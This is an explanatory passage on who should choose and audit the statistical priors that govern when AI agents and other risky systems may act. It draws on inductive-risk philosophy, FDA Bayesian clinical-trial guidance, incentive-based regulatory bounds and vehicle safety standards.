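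The exact posterior of a large statistical model is rarely computable, so auditors also need approximations. Giordano and colleagues use variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. They then calculate how this approximation would shift if the prior changed. In their experiments, the method was over ten times faster than the usual sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, and its covariances closely matched those from sampling. The method is reliable only if the approximation gets the relevant averages right. It also measures only the effect of small changes to the prior, so it can miss a hypothesis that would matter only if it had much more weight. Sampling can miss hypotheses too. If a dangerous hypothesis has a posterior probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it.

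Plans with many steps are even harder to audit. Changing the prior changes what the agent expects to learn, and so which later actions it would choose. The auditor must therefore compute a new plan for each prior, when finding even one exactly may take too much computation. The CBI theorems don't help because they concern a fixed system with a simple record of successes and failures. Salako and Muhammad leave claims about several properties at once to future work, and they have not proved how fast their numerical method converges in general.

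With a trained language model, auditors don't even have the list. They could train copies of the model on opposite beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, and compare the copies' choices. This would show how a decision responds to the changes they tested, but it wouldn't put an upper limit on the effect of an untested change.

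## Who should choose the prior?

An audit can show that a decision depends on giving one alarming world model less than 0.09 per cent of the prior. Somebody then has to judge whether that share is too low, and that person largely controls how long the agent stays cautious. The candidates are the developer, the operator, experts in the field, a regulator, and the people an accident would hurt.

### What each candidate knows and stands to gain

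| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from a bolder or more cautious prior | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design, test results and earlier failures | A bolder prior brings earlier sales; a cautious one pays only if accidents would cost the developer enough | Customers, courts and regulators, if they can see the prior |
| Operator | Local conditions, maintenance and near misses | A bolder prior raises output; a cautious one protects staff whose managers punish accidents more than delays | Employers, insurers and licensing bodies |
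| Domain experts | The causes of harm and the record of similar systems | Either, if fees or reputation depend on the answer | Other experts and calibration tests, which say little about rare events |
| Regulator | Results from many companies | A cautious prior avoids blame for accidents; a bolder one avoids complaints about delay | Legislatures, courts and advisory panels |
| People exposed to the harm | How an accident would affect them and how much they would mind | A cautious prior protects them; a bolder one helps if they badly need the product | Usually nobody, unless they act through a representative body |

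The developer usually knows the system best and often has the most to gain from a bold prior. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, raising the prior confidence in the safety goal from 10 to 90 per cent saved about 400 million test miles.

A limit on acceptable risk doesn't remove this incentive if the developer can still choose the prior. Suppose the developer in the 999-loss example keeps the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss, with the rest falling on its neighbours. With the uniform prior, it would like to act after 99 safe observations instead of 999. A regulator then forbids any action with a mean harm probability of 0.001 or more. The developer can comply by adopting a Beta(0.1,0.9) prior, which allows the action after 100 safe observations. This prior sounds cautious because it starts with a 10 per cent chance of harm, but its weight is so low that safe observations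 quickly reduce that estimate.

Giving the neighbours sole control has the opposite problem. If they get none of the gain, they have reason to refuse any action that has any chance of harming them, even if it would benefit society as a whole. A share of the gain would give them a reason to accept some risk.

### Whether the choice is a value judgment

The argument from inductive risk implies that expertise alone cannot settle who is right. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the 999-loss example, if the loss from harm were only 9 units, an agent with the uniform prior would act after nine safe observations. *Inductive Risk* describes how Heather Douglas later developed the argument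 and concluded that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when they set the burden of proof.

Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Whoever has to act can then weigh these probabilities against the consequences. This division of labour fits the view that caution belongs in the objective, and it works well when data are plentiful. After a million safe trials, the uniform prior gives a harm probability of about one in a million and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. Both are far below 0.001, so the decision is the same whichever one the scientist reports.

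Jeffrey's reply is less convincing when the record is short. After 700 safe trials, the two priors lead to opposite decisions, so a scientist who reports the result of only one has in effect made the decision. Reporting both is more honest, but then the person who acts has to choose between them and can't tell from the trials which is right. The scientist can't report the result of every possible prior either, because for a barely tested action the results would range from near-certain safety to near-certain harm. Someone has to decide which far-fetched dangers to leave out, and it is reasonable to take more care over those that would kill people.

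Rudner also argued, against the proposal that scientists only report probabilities, that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is the right one. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, strengthens this argument as it applies to scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

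None of this justifies exaggerating a forecast. The consequences of error should affect which dangers to investigate, how much evidence to collect before setting the prior, and what to do when the evidence supports several priors equally well. Experts have no special authority over how to weigh those consequences, so the people who would live with them have a good claim to take part in these choices.

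### How drug and device regulation divides the work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when a company wants to use a prior in a clinical trial. Its current proposal for drugs and biological products is *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft announced on 12 January. A September paper on software for documenting priors, *bayprior* (2026), still calls it a draft.

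Under the draft, the trial's sponsor proposes the prior. Before the trial starts, the sponsor should write the full prior into the protocol, along with the evidence for it, any sources it left out, and its reasons. It should also plan to repeat the analysis with a range of other reasonable priors and report how the conclusions change. The draft leaves the choice of software and diagnostic tests for this sensitivity analysis to the sponsor. FDA reviews the proposal and advises the sponsor to allow time for the two sides to agree on a prior. After the trial, FDA decides whether to approve the product.

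The costs of error mostly enter through a separate success criterion, which often has the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. If the posterior probability of a benefit is 98 per cent, FDA and the sponsor have to consider whether a 2 per cent chance of an ineffective drug is small enough. The answer can depend on how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. This is close to the division that Jeffrey recommended.

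But the draft doesn't entirely separate beliefs from the consequences of errors. It allows sceptical priors, which treat large benefits as unlikely, as an alternative to a stricter rule for ending a trial early. In that case the sponsor may choose the prior partly to limit false approvals, not only to describe what people knew before the trial.

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that most successful Bayesian submissions so far kept to a conventional limit on false positives, usually at most a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug passes. This limit removes much of the advantage of a bold prior, because a sponsor who uses one has to meet a higher value of c.

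The conventional limit works less well for some trials, such as paediatric trials of drugs that adults already take. The sponsor has relevant evidence from adults, and ignoring it would mean testing more children than necessary. But if the adult results counted at full strength, they could meet the success criterion before any child took the drug, and the children's results might hardly matter. FDA therefore often prefers a prior centred on the benefit seen in adults but with a wider spread.

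For medical devices, FDA's final *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) calls for the company and the agency to agree in advance on both the prior and the statistical model, and warns that changing either later may undermine the trial's validity. An FDA advisory panel can still question the agreed prior, especially if it comes from expert opinion, and approval may stall if panel members disagree with the experts. The company should also include unfavourable earlier studies, because a prior built only from favourable ones would be biased.

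### What a company's spending reveals

A company may misreport its prior if a regulator asks for it. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, suggest that the regulator look at what the company is willing to pay for.

Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R to the company, and an ineffective drug has at most a probability τ of passing. A company that wants to make money runs the trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that the drug is both ineffective and approved is at most τ. Dividing one by the other gives

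P(ineffective | approved) ≤ τR / C

where the probabilities are the company's own. The regulator gets this limit without choosing a prior or asking for one.

Bates and colleagues use a cost of $50 million and consider a protocol with two trials, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive. An ineffective drug passes both about once in 1,600 attempts. If approval is worth $1 billion to the company, at most 1.25 per cent of approvals should be mistakes. If it is worth $100 billion, the formula gives 125 per cent, which sets no limit, because the company might pay for trials of a drug it expects to fail.

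The company's beliefs could also be wrong. Bates and colleagues prove a version of the result that doesn't depend on those beliefs. If companies as a group expect to at least break even at the drugs' true approval rates, the same limit holds for the expected share of false approvals.

For AI, the method would be weakest where tests are cheap and a release is very profitable. If an evaluation costs $10 million and permission to release a model is worth $10 billion, keeping mistaken approvals below 25 per cent requires a test that an unsafe model passes at most once in 4,000 attempts, and any evaluator would find it hard to show that a test is that reliable.

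Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this approach to companies that collect evidence over time and can stop whenever they like. The regulator keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1, and an ineffective product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a score of a. If the company pays C to enter and gains rⱼ when the score first reaches aⱼ, the maker of an ineffective product cannot expect a profit as long as

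Σ rⱼ / aⱼ ≤ C

For example, if entry costs $50 million, the regulator could grant access to a $500 million market at a score of 20 and to a further $2.5 billion market at a score of 100. Each step gives an ineffective product an expected gain of at most $25 million.

An AI regulator could similarly widen a model's release in stages. The regulator would still have to define an unacceptable product. The scheme only removes the developer's expected profit from releasing such a product, and doesn't compensate people harmed by an early, limited release.

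### Standards for vehicle software

The division of labour is different for vehicle software. Under ISO 26262, the basic functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people can control it. The rating determines how rigorous and independent the safety work must be. More serious consequences of error therefore raise the burden of proof, as Douglas recommends. A related standard, UL 4600, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim. In their summary of these standards, Salako and Muhammad describe no requirement that specifies which statistical prior an assessor should use.

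According to Zhao and colleagues, some regulatory guidance suggests default priors such as the Jeffreys prior. In their own method, an assessor looks at similar systems that passed the same checks, estimates what share of them later proved free of safety faults, and lowers that figure to allow for doubts about the records. Outsiders can check such a prior more easily than an opinion, although the assessor still has to decide which systems count as similar.

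### What carries over to AI developers

Like a drug company, an AI developer knows its product best, gains from a favourable decision and produces much of the evidence. The case for fixing the prior before testing, and for giving someone else the power to reject it, is therefore just as strong for AI as for drugs.

A drug trial addresses a narrow question about one product, so the sponsor can write down a prior for the answer. But an AI agent may take thousands of kinds of action, and if it runs on a language model, nobody can write down its prior. Regulators can more easily govern the prior that a developer or outside assessor uses to estimate the agent's risk. That prior affects whether the agent gets access to the valve, even if it doesn't change what the agent expects.

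As with adult data in children's trials, evidence from an earlier model calls for a wider prior, since the new model may behave differently.

A law, company safety framework or outside assessment covers priors only if it requires someone to state which dangers they considered, how likely each seemed before testing, and what evidence supported those figures. They should also report whether another reasonable prior would have changed the decision. A duty to publish a risk assessment is not enough by itself, because someone could meet it by stating only that the risk is "low" after testing.

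### Options for assigning the authority

The least intrusive option is to let developers choose the prior and make them disclose it. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, recommends translating a prior into equivalent data, so that readers can examine its source as critically as they would a study's. For example, a Beta(1,9999) prior is the same as a uniform prior plus 9,998 safe attempts. A regulator or neighbour can then ask where those attempts took place. However, people who find the answer unconvincing may have no power to stop the action. The developer may also have tried many priors and disclosed the one that gave the result it wanted, unless it had to register its choice before testing.

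A regulator could instead set a default prior for everyone, which would prevent this kind of shopping. But a default ignores real differences in knowledge. A car with a thoroughly verified emergency brake is treated like a car without one, so the developer gets no credit for the verification. Oke's proposals suggest a compromise in which a reference analysis leaves out informative priors and the developer has to justify any departure with published research instead of a single expert's opinion. That helps where research exists. For a new kind of AI action, the regulator might have nothing better than the uniform or Jeffreys prior, and would have to defend its choice between them even though their results differ by a factor of two.

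Another option is to have opposed parties hold rival priors and allow an action only if it passes under both. In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this could make. They simulate drug trials in which investigators with a very wide prior declare success as soon as their posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95 per cent. A sceptical reviewer expects any effect to be small. If the investigators analyse the data 100 times during the trial, someone who shares their prior should put the odds that a declared success is real at 499 to 1, but the sceptic should put them at only 2.8 to 1. With a single analysis at the end, the sceptic's odds would be 19 to 1.

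The sceptic could also block everything by choosing an extreme prior. Massonnaud and colleagues tested trials in which the investigators had set the error rates to suit their own, narrower prior. For a reviewer who was sure enough that any effect was tiny, a declared success gave odds below 1.25 to 1, barely better than even. Two sides with rival priors therefore need a neutral body that can reject an unreasonable prior from either of them. People exposed to the harm could appoint the sceptic, which would give them influence without requiring them to do the statistics.

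Requiring a worst-case check, such as conservative Bayesian inference, would stop the developer from benefiting from unjustified details of the prior. But the developer would still have an incentive to overstate the beliefs the check relies on, such as its confidence that a car meets its safety goal, so somebody else would have to approve those beliefs. For an AI agent with a long record, somebody else would also have to decide which alternative priors the check must cover, because a check with no limits would reject nearly every action.
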